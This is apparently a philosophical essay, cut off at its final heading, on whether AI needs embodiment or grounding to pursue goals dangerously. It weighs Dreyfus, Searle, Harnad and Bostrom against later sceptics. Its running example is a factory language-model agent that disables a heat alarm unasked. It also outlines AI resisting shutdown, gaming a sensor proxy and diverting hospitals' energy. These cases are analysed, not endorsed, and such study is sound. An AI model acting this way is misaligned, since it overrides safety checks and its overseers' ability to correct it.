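# Does an AI Need a Grounded Understanding of the Physical World to Pursue Goals Dangerously?

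## What is the disagreement about?

Most arguments that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe describe a system that competently pursues a goal its makers did not intend. One group of critics disputes that such a system could have a goal in the relevant sense. Many of them draw on Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who criticised AI research for decades. *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) describes how Dreyfus saw people as embodied "skillful copers", who find their way about the world by practical skill before they think explicitly about it. These critics argue that a computer program has no such skills and so cannot have real goals about physical things, which makes the fear that it will pursue one over human objections overstated. Others reply that a system that steers towards an outcome can do harm whether or not its internal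 states mean anything.

Suppose the owner of a paperclip factory connects a language model to the control software and types an instruction to increase output. The model has no body or camera. It receives text, including hourly counts from a sensor at the end of the line, and produces text. The software carries out some of that text as commands, such as to run a machine faster, order more steel wire, or move maintenance to Sunday. Output rises for a month. When a wire supplier fails, the model orders from another. When a heat alarm keeps stopping the fastest machine, the model issues a command that disables the alarm, although nobody asked for that.

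Developers train a language model by having a neural network guess the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and adjusting the network's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The model becomes an agent when a program executes the commands in its output and returns the results as new input. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines a digital agent by this loop, in which the agent's outputs influence its later inputs.

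The factory is a small version of a well-known thought experiment. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. This intellect, which vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip facilities. According to *Paperclip Maximizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, many readers took the story to be about a badly chosen instruction, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who discussed the idea early on, has since said that the intended lesson was about a goal that nobody gave the system and that its internal processes happened to converge on. The disabled alarm fits either reading, since it could come from following the owner's words too literally or from some tendency that training left behind.

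### The argument for AI risk, in outline

The standard argument for AI risk rests on two theses that Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A very capable system could, for example, aim only to count grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. In the usual continuation of the argument, which Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, people struggle to specify what they want, discover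 that the system is doing something else, and try to correct it or shut it down. The system resists because it cannot achieve its objective if it no longer exists, and if it has meanwhile become far more capable than they are, they lose. Both theses are disputed. For instance, AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* reports that the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thought it vastly overstated to call catastrophe the default outcome.

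### The embodiment argument and the reply

The embodiment critics object at an earlier point. Before anyone asks which goals an AI system will have, they say, someone has to show that it can have goals about the physical world at all. Applied to the factory, their argument runs:

1. A system can have a goal about physical things, such as paperclips, only if its internal states are grounded, that is, connected in the right way to those things.
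2. Grounding requires a body.
3. The language model in the factory has no body.
4. So it has no goals about paperclips or any other physical thing.
5. A system with no goals about physical things cannot be dangerous by pursuing them.
6. So the model cannot be dangerous by pursuing goals about physical things.

The reply, in the same form:

1. The harm a system does depends on the outcome towards which its behaviour steers, and on how well it steers.
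2. A system can steer towards an outcome, correcting its course when something pushes it off, without any of its states meaning anything.
3. So a system whose states mean nothing can still do harm.
4. The model in the factory steers towards more paperclips.
5. So it can do harm by steering, whatever its states do or do not mean.

Someone who gives this reply can accept the whole embodiment argument, because it concludes only that the model does not pursue goals in a demanding sense of the word. Even if that is true, the heat alarm is still off. To conclude that "fears of catastrophe are overstated", the critic also needs a reason to think that a system without such goals will never steer events well enough, for long enough in unfamiliar situations, to do serious damage. Dreyfus had such a reason. He thought that a machine without a body cannot tell what matters in the situation it is in.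 If he was right, the problem with the reply is in its fourth step, because a bodiless system might manage one well-ordered factory but be unable to cope outside it.

The disputes about meaning and competence call for different evidence. Researchers can test what a system can do, but whether its states mean anything may remain a philosophical question long after everyone agrees about what the system did.

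John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, reached a similar verdict without relying on the need for a body. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his judgement that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people is "not a real danger", because such machines have, literally speaking, no motivation and no agency. In a passage reproduced in The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, Searle found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious mind had programmed to kill every human in sight, but thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do so on their own, from their own beliefs and desires. Anticipating the objection that only behaviour matters, he accepted that behaviour is enough when the job is flying an aeroplane, but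 argued that anyone who worries about a maliciously motivated superintelligence should care whether the malice is real. *Searle vs Bostrom*, a forum discussion of the review, contrasts this with a passage by David Chalmers, who argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

Searle's point about malice does not seem to help with the factory case. Nobody suspects the model of malice. The alarm was in the way of making more paperclips, and the standard argument does not require ill will. Bostrom had allowed for a system built so strangely that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. He preferred the neutral term "optimization process" for such a system, but he did not think it would fall outside the orthogonality thesis.

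### Three senses of "goal"

The word "goal" can mean three things, which is part of the difficulty. A *functional goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, with corrections when something pushes it off course. A *represented goal* is a functional goal that the system pursues using an internal state that stands for the outcome. A *cared-about goal* is a goal whose success or failure matters to the system itself.

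A thermostat has a functional goal and not much else. If someone opens a window in winter, it runs the furnace until the room is back at 70 degrees, but a cold room is not bad for the thermostat. Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), points out that an observer may interpret the thermostat as following a rule about when to turn the furnace on and off, although it contains no explicit representation of that rule. It acts in accordance with the rule without actually following it. The line between functional and represented goals is not sharp, since someone could insist that the dial's position stands for 70 degrees, which would give the thermostat a represented goal of a very minimal sort.

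The internal state is easier to find in a chess program. Searle, reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in The New York Review of Books, described how Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, chose its moves. It examined 200 million positions a second, looking ahead about twelve levels of move and countermove. It scored each final position using some 8,000 factors, so that losing its own queen lowered the score and taking the opponent's raised it. It then scored the earlier positions according to where they led, and selected the move that led to the highest score. If Kasparov closed off one promising line, the same procedure found another, so the machine clearly had a functional goal. The high scores also look like a represented goal, since they mark the positions worth reaching and the machine uses them to pick its moves.

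Searle argued that Deep Blue's symbols stood for chess positions only to its programmers, and that nothing in the computer kept them from standing for baseball plays or dance steps instead. Deep Blue still beat Kasparov. Searle did not dispute this, but he thought it irrelevant to questions about the mind, which is a fair position if the question is about the mind. Nothing in its procedure gave Deep Blue a stake in the result like the one Kasparov had.

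A hungry fox presumably has goals in all three senses. If the rabbit doubles back, the fox turns after it. If the rabbit runs behind a hedge, the fox goes round to the other side, so something in its brain seems to keep track of the rabbit. And if enough hunts fail, the fox starves. Several theories of mind start from this last fact. Ma and Narayanan discuss the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who ties rationality to homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps its internal condition within survivable limits. They answer that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, and that an equally complex goal in an equally complex digital environment could require as much intelligence. They add that an "uncaring" algorithm would count as intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. They are arguing that such an algorithm is possible, and do not claim to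 have built one. Still, their argument gives some reason to doubt that only a creature with something to lose could keep pursuing a goal through one obstacle after another.

The model in the factory, as described, has a functional goal, because when it lost a supplier it found another. The two sides disagree about whether it also has a represented goal. The owner's instruction is in its input and must have some effect on its internal states, but the embodiment critic denies that any of those states stands for paperclips. There is no sign of a cared-about goal, since the model is no worse off if a warehouse full of paperclips rusts. If the embodiment argument is sound, it rules out represented goals about physical things, and probably cared-about ones too, but it does not obviously rule out functional goals.

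### Content, grounding and embodiment

The *content* of a belief, goal or other internal state is what it is about. The fox's state is about a rabbit, and the question about the factory is whether any of the language model's states is about paperclips. *Grounding* is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things they are about, whether through a body or in some other way. *Embodiment* is having a body with needs and skills through which a system deals with its surroundings. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment more broadly, as spatial presence in the physical world, so a welding robot bolted to the factory floor has it. A critic who follows Dreyfus would say that the robot lacks the kind of embodiment that matters, because it has no needs and copes with nothing beyond its programmed movements.

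The modern discussion of grounding goes back to Harnad's paper of 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would find that every entry led to more Chinese characters, and would never learn what any of them meant. A program that only manipulates symbols by their shape is in the same position, because its symbols have meaning for the people who read them but not for the program. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad's subject was chiefly the link between symbols and physical objects. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) separates this from the wider puzzle of how anything can be about anything, which philosophers call intentionality.

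Harnad thought machines could get off the merry-go-round. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress that he was criticising only symbolic AI, the hand-written rules and symbols of his day, whereas Searle's criticism also covered neural networks. Harnad proposed neural networks as part of the solution. A network that receives sensory images, with feedback on which ones to call "horse", learns the features that separate horses from everything else, and this gives the word a causal connection to the animals. Other words can inherit such a connection from the words used to define them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could pick out a zebra the first time they saw one. A language model is a neural network, so Harnad's argument does not apply to it as it is written. But a model trained only on text has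 never received sensory images either, so the worry about the dictionary returns in a new form.

The horse example requires a sensor, feedback and a good deal of learning, but not hunger or a body that could be hurt. Harnad did want a complete model to manipulate objects as well as name them, but grounding in his sense is clearly different from embodiment in Dreyfus's, and a system could have some of one and none of the other. In the factory, for example, the sensor at the end of the line sends the model an hourly count that depends on real paperclips, and the model's commands change how many there are. This connects the model's inputs to paperclips in both directions, without a body.

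Ma and Narayanan agree with the embodiment critic that an AI needs grounding, but argue that grounding doesn't require a body. A system that only manipulates symbols, they argue, cannot rank one state of the world above another, and so has nothing to aim for. In their view, an agent that works on the internet, tries things and gets consistent feedback has all the grounding that motivation requires. They concede that bodies make physical intuition far easier to learn, that a body may turn out to be the only workable way to acquire it, and that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems.

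A follower of Dreyfus would not find the hourly count very impressive, because it connects the model to only one number. When that number drops, the cause might be a worn die, a strike, a public holiday or a broken sensor, and the count does not show which of these is worth looking into.

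## Why did Dreyfus think a machine without a body cannot tell what matters?

When the hourly count in the paperclip factory drops, an experienced supervisor notices that one machine sounds wrong, or remembers that a new batch of wire arrived yesterday, and goes to look, without first listing everything that might be true of the factory. Dreyfus thought that AI researchers had failed to reproduce this ability, and that people have it because they have bodies and a long history of using them. Dreyfus (2007) gives his reasons at length in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, taking much of the argument from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

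### Facts, functions and frames

In the 1960s Dreyfus taught a course on Heidegger at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where students from the AI laboratory told him they were succeeding where philosophers had failed. Their symbolic AI programs drew conclusions from hand-written facts and rules. Marvin Minsky, who headed the laboratory, was convinced that a few million facts about objects, including what they were for, would give a machine common sense.

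Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write down what an object is for. A programmer can record that a hammer's function is hammering, but on Heidegger's view this only adds one more fact about the hammer. It leaves out how hammers go together with nails and other equipment, what people build with them, and the skill of swinging one. Heidegger called the way a tool figures in its user's activity *readiness-to-hand*. A carpenter absorbed in driving nails hardly notices the hammer, let alone examines it as an object with a list of properties. Dreyfus suggests that Heidegger, at his best, would have denied that a hammer lying in a drawer has readiness-to-hand at all.

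A programmer could respond by writing down more facts, such as that hammers go with nails, nails with planks, and planks with houses. Even if the list were complete, the machine would still have to find the few facts that bear on its situation, and Dreyfus thought this *relevance problem* was much harder than storing the facts. One version is the *frame problem*. When something changes, a program that holds a description of the world has to work out which of its recorded facts are still true. If the factory moves its wire store to another building, the price of wire stays the same but the time needed to fetch it changes. Checking millions of facts after every change would take far too long, and a program can skip the irrelevant ones only if it already has a way to identify them.

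Minsky proposed organising the facts into frames, which are descriptions of typical situations, such as a child's birthday party, with their essential features and default assumptions. (The frame problem is an older term and is not named after these.) Once a program has selected the birthday frame, it can attend to presents and cake and ignore the neighbour's car. But it must first recognise the scene as a birthday party, which requires picking out the features that count. If it needs another frame to identify those features, it needs a further one to select that frame, and so on without end. Dreyfus took this regress as a sign that the whole approach was flawed and that adding more facts would not help.

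The regress argument seems to show that a system cannot select every relevant fact by consulting a further description. But it does not show that only a body can stop the regress, since any mechanism that responds to a scene without first looking up a description would do so. Dreyfus needed a separate account of how people stop the regress, and the body is part of that account.

### How people escape the regress

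Dreyfus thought that thinking about facts rests on *background coping*, a skilled and unreflective way of dealing with one's surroundings that involves no inner representation of the world. In his example, someone who has spent years in classrooms ignores the chalk dust in the corners and the chalk marks on the desks, but attends to the marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows. She takes it for granted that writing on the board will not affect the windows, even if she writes "open windows". Dreyfus thought that her past experience of which changes mattered had shaped how the room looks to her, so she never has to sort through facts about it.

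Dreyfus took the underlying idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who used the term *intentional arc* for a feedback loop between a person with a body and the world as that person perceives it. Dealing with one situation refines how the person sees the next, which leads them to respond in a more refined way. For example, a street that confuses a newcomer simply looks like the way home to someone who has lived in the city for years.

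Dreyfus also wanted a mechanism, and he found a candidate in the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's studies of rabbits. When a hungry rabbit sniffs around and finds food, connections in the smell region of its brain grow stronger according to how well the food satisfied its need. When the rabbit is hungry again and meets a similar smell, that whole region settles into a distinctive pattern of activity. Freeman argued that this pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, which is something to eat, rather than describing a carrot. Learning a new smell also shifts the patterns for all the others. If this is right, the rabbit's needs have already shaped its brain's response to the smell, so the brain never has to collect meaningless data and then pick out what matters.

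Freeman had programmed this model on a computer, and Dreyfus did not object to that. In a note he suggested adding temporal difference reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from repeated trials which actions lead to reward. So he did not rule out that a computer could tell what is relevant, but he thought it would have to learn this through something like the rabbit's history of needs and successes.

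Dreyfus saw that moving between settings is harder to explain than acting within a familiar one, such as the classroom. Someone betting on a horse race can usually consider just the horse's age, the jockey, past performance and the competition. Occasionally, though, the decisive fact is that the horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. An experienced bettor can recognise that such a fact matters when they come across it, but no programmer could list all such facts in advance, because anything in experience may turn out to be relevant to anything else. Dreyfus admitted that this makes the bettor's ability seem magical. He argued that it need not be, because other situations that mattered in the past remain at the edge of a person's attention and can draw the person in when something changes.

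This explanation is weaker than the one he gives for the classroom. Years of experience with warm rooms may well explain why someone opens a window. But the bettor may never have heard of a jockey quarrelling with an owner before a race, and presumably relies on what he knows about angry people in general. Saying that the quarrel draws his attention doesn't explain how his brain picked out that connection from countless others. Dreyfus himself wrote that time would tell whether Freeman's model was on the right track.

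### Robots and penguins

By the late 1980s, some researchers at MIT had come to accept parts of Dreyfus's view and were building systems with no internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made mobile robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored description. Brooks thought he had dealt with the frame problem, because his robots had no description that could go out of date when something moved.

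Dreyfus called this an important advance but thought it avoided the problem. Brooks's robots responded to a small set of fixed features that their sensors could pick up, and they did not learn. They never had to notice that something unimportant a minute ago had become important. Dreyfus therefore meant more by a body than sensors and motors. The robots had both and moved around real rooms, but nothing in those rooms mattered to them the way food matters to a rabbit. He was harsher about Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett planned as a successor to the insect-like machines, and that ended up in a museum. Borrowing a joke from his brother Stuart, he said that treating such machines as a step towards human intelligence was like treating the first monkey to climb a tree as progress towards the moon.

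Phil Agre and David Chapman's program Pengi played a video game called Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Agre had deliberately drawn on Heidegger. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, rather than tracking each block as a separate object with its own properties, so any block in the right position counted as something to kick. Dreyfus conceded that Agre had in one respect understood Heidegger's readiness-to-hand better than he had. But when a block came close, a rule determined Pengi's response. The programmers had decided in advance everything that could be relevant in the game, and Pengi learned nothing from playing it.

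He had made a similar complaint about the "microworlds" of the early 1970s, such as the simplified world of toy blocks in which Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU obeyed typed commands. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argue that researchers could never join such domains together to reach the everyday world. They say the worlds of business and the theatre make sense only against a background of common human concerns, which microworlds lack.

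### What kind of body?

Dreyfus thought that even a working model of Freeman's brain dynamics would not solve the problem, because what people find significant depends on their needs, their size, how they move, and their culture. The program would also have to model a body very much like a human one, with desires, pleasures and pains, and he thought this had no chance of happening.

On this wording, a detailed simulation of a body would do as well as a real one. Dreyfus also asks for a *human* body because his standard is acting intelligently in the human world. By his own account, rabbits can tell what matters to a rabbit without any human culture. So his argument leaves open whether a system unlike us could have its own sense of relevance, but it gives a reason to expect that such a system would often miss what matters to people. That would still be a serious handicap in a factory, where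 things like invoices, shifts and safety rules matter only because of human purposes.

It is also unclear what the body contributes. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, distinguishes needing a body to have intelligence from needing one to develop it. He finds the first implausible for abstract thought, since people can lose limbs or become paralysed and still reason as well as before. He finds the second more likely, because children's first words and numbers concern things they can see and handle, and abstract thinking may grow out of those skills. If a body is needed only to develop intelligence, a machine without one might be able to take over what others developed with theirs.

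### From relevance to goals

Dreyfus's 2007 paper is about intelligence and does not discuss AI systems with dangerous goals, so this paragraph extends his argument to them. To want more paperclips, a system has to recognise paperclips, which is not trivial outside a tidy setting. It has to judge, for example, whether a clip too bent to hold paper still counts. The system also has to recognise obstacles. A heat alarm that stops the fastest machine may be an obstacle to production or a warning of a fire that would end it, and a public holiday is a different kind of obstacle. It also has to recognise when the job is done, or when the warehouse is so full that making more would defeat the owner's purpose. Nobody could list all the relevant considerations in advance, any more than they could for the horse race. If a system without a body cannot tell what matters, then on this extended argument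 it has only a tendency to raise a number in conditions that somebody else has arranged, not a goal about paperclips that would survive a change of circumstances.

Dreyfus thought that people often have no inner picture of their goal, so he could not make this point by saying that the factory model lacks one. In skilled activity, he wrote, people move towards a better grip on their situation without knowing what the best grip would be. He compared this to a plane following a radio beacon that sends a signal only when the plane strays off course. This is very close to a functional goal. He would have to object instead to how far the model's steering reaches, and some later authors infer from such limits that AI is safe.

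### What carries over to trained networks?

Most of the argument about hand-written facts does not apply to a language model. A trained network stores its knowledge across the strengths of its connections, not as a list of statements from which it must select. It responds to an input without a separate search for the right frame. Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed this and thought neural networks might prove Heidegger right by showing that a system can behave intelligently without a theory of its surroundings.

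They suspected, however, that the old problem would return as a problem about generalisation. A network that has learned to give a certain output for some examples should give the same output for further examples of the same type, but there is more than one way to define the type. Similarly, intelligence-test puzzles that ask how a sequence continues have more than one possible answer, and people agree on one because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that gives an unexpected answer may have failed to generalise, or it may have been following a different definition of the type. Brey gives the example of someone who has only eaten apples indoors and has to judge whether apples are also edible outside.

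Designers can build a network to find only the generalisations they consider reasonable. The Dreyfuses argued that the common sense then belongs to the designers, and that the network will fail in contexts they did not foresee. They thought a network could reach humanlike generalisations from its own experience only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body that could be injured. Brey adds that it would also have to learn as a growing human does and have millions of processing units, whereas the networks of his day had at most thousands.

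Networks of that size are now common, but none has had a human childhood. Language models have instead learned from an enormous record of what people with bodies found worth writing down, a source the Dreyfuses did not consider. A newspaper's account of a horse race may mention the jockey's quarrel with the owner, but it is unlikely to mention the colour of the jockey's socks. A model that learns to predict such text has to pick up some of these judgements about what matters. A defender of Dreyfus could say that this is only designer-supplied common sense on a vast scale, and that it will fail in situations the text does not cover. That may be true, but it is a prediction about performance that people can test. How much a system can learn about the physical world from text or video is a separate question.

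The generalisation problem also applies to goals, which does not help the critic. Suppose a network learns to increase paperclip output, and its developers later discover that it was pursuing a different measure of success, such as a high sensor reading. As long as the sensor counted real paperclips, nobody could have seen the difference. If someone then finds a way to raise the reading without making paperclips, the network may use it, with all its other skills intact. This resembles the lesson Yudkowsky wanted people to draw from the paperclip story, which was about a goal that nobody gave the system. The Dreyfuses gave a good reason to doubt that a network will pursue what its makers meant, but a weaker reason to think it will be ineffective.

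### A test in unfamiliar games

The most direct recent evidence on whether a bodiless system can find out what matters in a new situation comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes games in which the player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves, and plan its moves. Human players can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to figures revised in April. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects every developer's model to the games in the same way.

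Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used memory features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so the model has to judge what will matter later. OpenAI's memory features also retain the model's earlier hidden reasoning. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning effort, while its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting. Astra may therefore have done worse on the standard harness partly because it judged poorly what to write down, which is itself a small relevance problem. But an inconvenient way of storing information could produce the same gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness score is better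 for comparing models, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats it as the result that the benchmark supports.

Brute force does not seem to explain the results. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed for each level. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. In a separate set-up that let it write and run code, Astra played a maze game by first writing a program to find routes. It then added rules for combat, a program to predict how patrols would move, and another to compare those predictions with what happened. It took account of new things as they began to matter in the game, which Dreyfus had complained that Brooks's robots and Pengi could not do.

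A follower of Dreyfus could still object that the games are microworlds, in which rules and goals are fixed and the same action in the same state always has the same result. Nothing from outside can interfere, whereas a quarrel between jockey and owner can upset a horse race. ARC Prize itself says that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games clearly resemble Pengo, but they differ in an important way. Pengi's programmers decided what was relevant and built it into the program. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 also limited what could be relevant, but they left Astra to find out what it was.

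A defender might also point to how Astra played, which seems to me the more promising defence. It turned each game into a compact set of symbols and logical rules, which looks more like the old AI than like a carpenter absorbed in her work. Dreyfus and Dreyfus never denied that this can succeed where a domain has a theory. But they suspected that everyday life has none, and that a child who plays with liquids for years learns how they behave by acquiring many skilled responses rather than a set of principles. If so, Astra's method might fail in a kitchen.

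But this reply leaves Dreyfus with a much weaker claim. Astra has no needs and no body that can be hurt, yet it found enough of what mattered in games that nobody had explained to it. That makes it hard to maintain that a system without a humanlike body can handle only situations whose relevant features somebody has picked out for it. Such systems might still fail in open-ended settings, and puzzle games cannot settle whether they will.

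## Does lacking a body or a stake in the world make an AI safe?

Dreyfus drew no conclusion about danger in his 2007 paper, but several later writers have. Most of them think fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated because AI systems lack something that people have. Depending on the writer, the missing thing is concern for anything at all, being alive, common sense, or a brain too complex for any computer to imitate. Engineers might be able to add some of these to a machine, and a machine could do harm without some of the others.

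### Care and life

Thomson relies on Heidegger's idea that to be a person is to care about things. Nothing matters to a chair, and he thinks the same is true of current language models. He looked for evidence to support fears of an AI apocalypse and found only that models sometimes acquire abilities their programmers did not foresee, such as writing code. This did not impress him much, since the training data contained immense amounts of code. He finds the steps from there to a global catastrophe hazy, and suspects that people fill them in partly because they have long enjoyed stories about tools that turn on their makers.

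Thomson sees no evidence that AI systems are inventing their own ends, and he cannot see what would move an intelligence that cared about nothing to do so. But he concedes it is "more plausible" that a system could find surprising means to the ends people gave it, or set itself surprising subgoals along the way. The standard argument for AI risk requires little more than this. In the paperclip factory, the owner supplied the end, and disabling the heat alarm was a surprising means to it. Thomson describes a much larger case, suggested by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, in which a system diverts energy that hospitals and water-purification plants need. That system would not have to invent a new final end either. The remaining doubt is whether a system could carry out all the intermediate steps, which depends on its abilities and opportunities much more than on whether it cares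 about anything.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) draws a firmer conclusion from biology, that an algorithm cannot want or need anything. A living cell constantly makes and repairs its own parts, which biologists call *autopoiesis*. Its first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it that goal. Pursuing it doesn't require thought, since even a bacterium swims towards nutrients. An algorithm doesn't have to maintain itself, because someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting its performance. In Jaeger's view, its goals always come from outside, and so-called AI agents only mimic agency. He concludes that an unaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with the full range of human intelligence, is extremely unlikely to end up operating outside human control. He would prefer people to worry about how narrower AI affects human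 behaviour.

Jaeger cites Dreyfus on the frame problem and gives his own version of the regress argument, but he means something different by embodiment. In a cell, the genetic code and the physical machinery that reads it produce each other, whereas a computer's designers keep software and hardware as separate as they can. Putting the software in a robot would not change this, so even a robot that moved around the factory as skilfully as the supervisor would fail Jaeger's test.

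In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues that special fears of AI make sense only for a system that there is "something it is like" to be, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. He thinks a system could begin to have such experience if it had a location, a boundary, and a body that it sought to protect. A robot might meet these conditions, but GPT-3, the language model he discusses, met none of them. Rao accepts that AI could do harm. Trading algorithms might lose billions, and killer robots might kill more efficiently than missiles, but he considers these hard engineering problems of a familiar kind.

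Rao would presumably put the disabled heat alarm in the same category. But familiar engineering works only if people can notice a fault and correct it, and the standard argument is about systems that interfere with correction. Whether a system does that is a separate question from whether it has experiences. Rao's argument also applies only to systems like the ones he describes. A reader commenting under his essay asks whether he thinks nobody will ever train a powerful AI in a robot body, or that such an AI would not want to crush humanity, or that it would be unable to. In the essay, Rao gives only his estimate that a superhuman system of this sort is about as likely as the discovery that ghosts are real.

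### Common sense and complex systems

The computer scientist Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, draws on research into embodied cognition, which treats human thought as dependent on perception, action and emotion. She objects to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser and to a similar example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels decides to get rid of the people. She argues that both examples assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic human common sense. In people, intelligence is closely tied to emotions, desires, a sense of self and an everyday understanding of the world, and Mitchell thinks it far from clear that intelligence can be separated from them.

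Mitchell is probably right that a system able to outwit everyone would need to understand people very well. But Russell's machine could know that people want to survive and still not act on that knowledge. To rule this out, Mitchell would have to show that high intelligence brings humane values, not only knowledge of them. Her evidence is about human beings, and Deep Blue showed that a machine can have at least one kind of skill without human emotions. Her conclusion is cautious and leaves open how far the parts of human thinking can be separated. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) criticise people who treat gaps in our understanding of intelligence as a reason not to worry. Mitchell does not make that argument, and the uncertainty she describes would also count against confident predictions of safety.

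*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues on mathematical grounds that AGI on a computer is impossible. As Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) summarizes the argument, programmers would have to emulate the kind of system that produces human intelligence, the brain and nervous system. That system is complex, and nobody can model a complex system mathematically in a way that lets a computer emulate it. Its behaviour may depend on events long past, and new behaviour can appear at any stage, so a neural network that learns from samples of past behaviour is learning from a pattern that keeps changing. The review adds the example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped all the connections between them but still cannot model how the worm behaves.

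The review notes the influence of the philosopher Edmund Husserl and says that the book discusses Dreyfus, but the central argument doesn't depend on what either wrote about bodies. According to the publisher, the second edition (2025) keeps that argument unchanged. University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) treats the argument as an answer to fears of an AI dictator, and quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers the book describes would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus.

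The first step seems the weakest. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without emulating his brain. The brain also does many things besides thinking, as the review points out, so nobody knows how much of it a machine would have to copy. Even if the argument is sound, it only rules out machines that equal or exceed human intelligence in every area. It leaves open how far short of that a machine could fall and still do serious damage, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves expect narrow AI to transform people's lives. Astral Codex Ten suggests a more worrying conclusion from the same premises. People often build complex systems that they don't understand, so they might build an AI that is too complex for anyone to guarantee its safety.

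### Danger without intelligence

Hanna (2024), in *The Myth of AI, Existential Threat, Why The Myth Persists*, argues that a digital computer could not match the human mind, even in principle, because he thinks consciousness and thought require a living organism. He lists ten arguments but prefers not to rely on Searle's or Dreyfus's. Searle held that all human thinking is conscious, Dreyfus disagreed, and Hanna believes that defenders of AI have exploited the dispute. One of the eight arguments he does rely on is that machines are not organisms, for which he refers the reader to Landgrebe and Smith.

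Yet Hanna still thinks computers could be dangerous. He points out that nuclear and biological weapons are not intelligent either, and they could kill everyone. He fears that people who wrongly believe computers are intelligent will let them control missiles, drones and other deadly machines. This threat comes from misplaced human trust, so it does not support the paperclip story. But Hanna rejects machine intelligence about as completely as anyone could and still sees a threat to human existence, so the claim that an AI without a mind poses little danger needs its own argument.

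The critics make three such arguments, often without separating them: that a system without a body will be incompetent in the physical world, that its internal states will mean nothing, and that a system with no stake in anything will not have lasting goals of its own. Jaeger makes all three within a few pages.

### If no body means no competence

Claims about the limits of an AI's competence predict that it will fail in some situations. Jaeger argues that an algorithm lives in a "small world" where someone has already defined every problem, so it cannot compete with people when information is ambiguous or misleading. Mitchell describes how neural networks learn shortcuts that give the right answers in training and the wrong ones elsewhere. Researchers can test such claims by changing the factory in ways that its records do not cover and checking whether the model still performs well. To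 find out whether the lack of a body causes the failures, they would also have to test a system that has a body and comparable training. If both systems failed in the same places, something other than the lack of a body would be the cause.

GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar puzzle games already count against the strongest version of Jaeger's claim, although those games were much more orderly than a factory.

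To argue that these failures lower the risk, a critic would have to show that they affect abilities a harmful course of action needs, that they will persist as systems improve, and that they are harmless in themselves. A model that cannot fold a shirt may still be able to order ten tonnes of wire and reschedule the maintenance crew. A model that does not understand what heat does to a machine is less likely to outmanoeuvre the factory's owner in a long struggle for control, which is the danger the standard argument describes, but it is more likely to burn the factory down by accident.

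### If no body means no meaning

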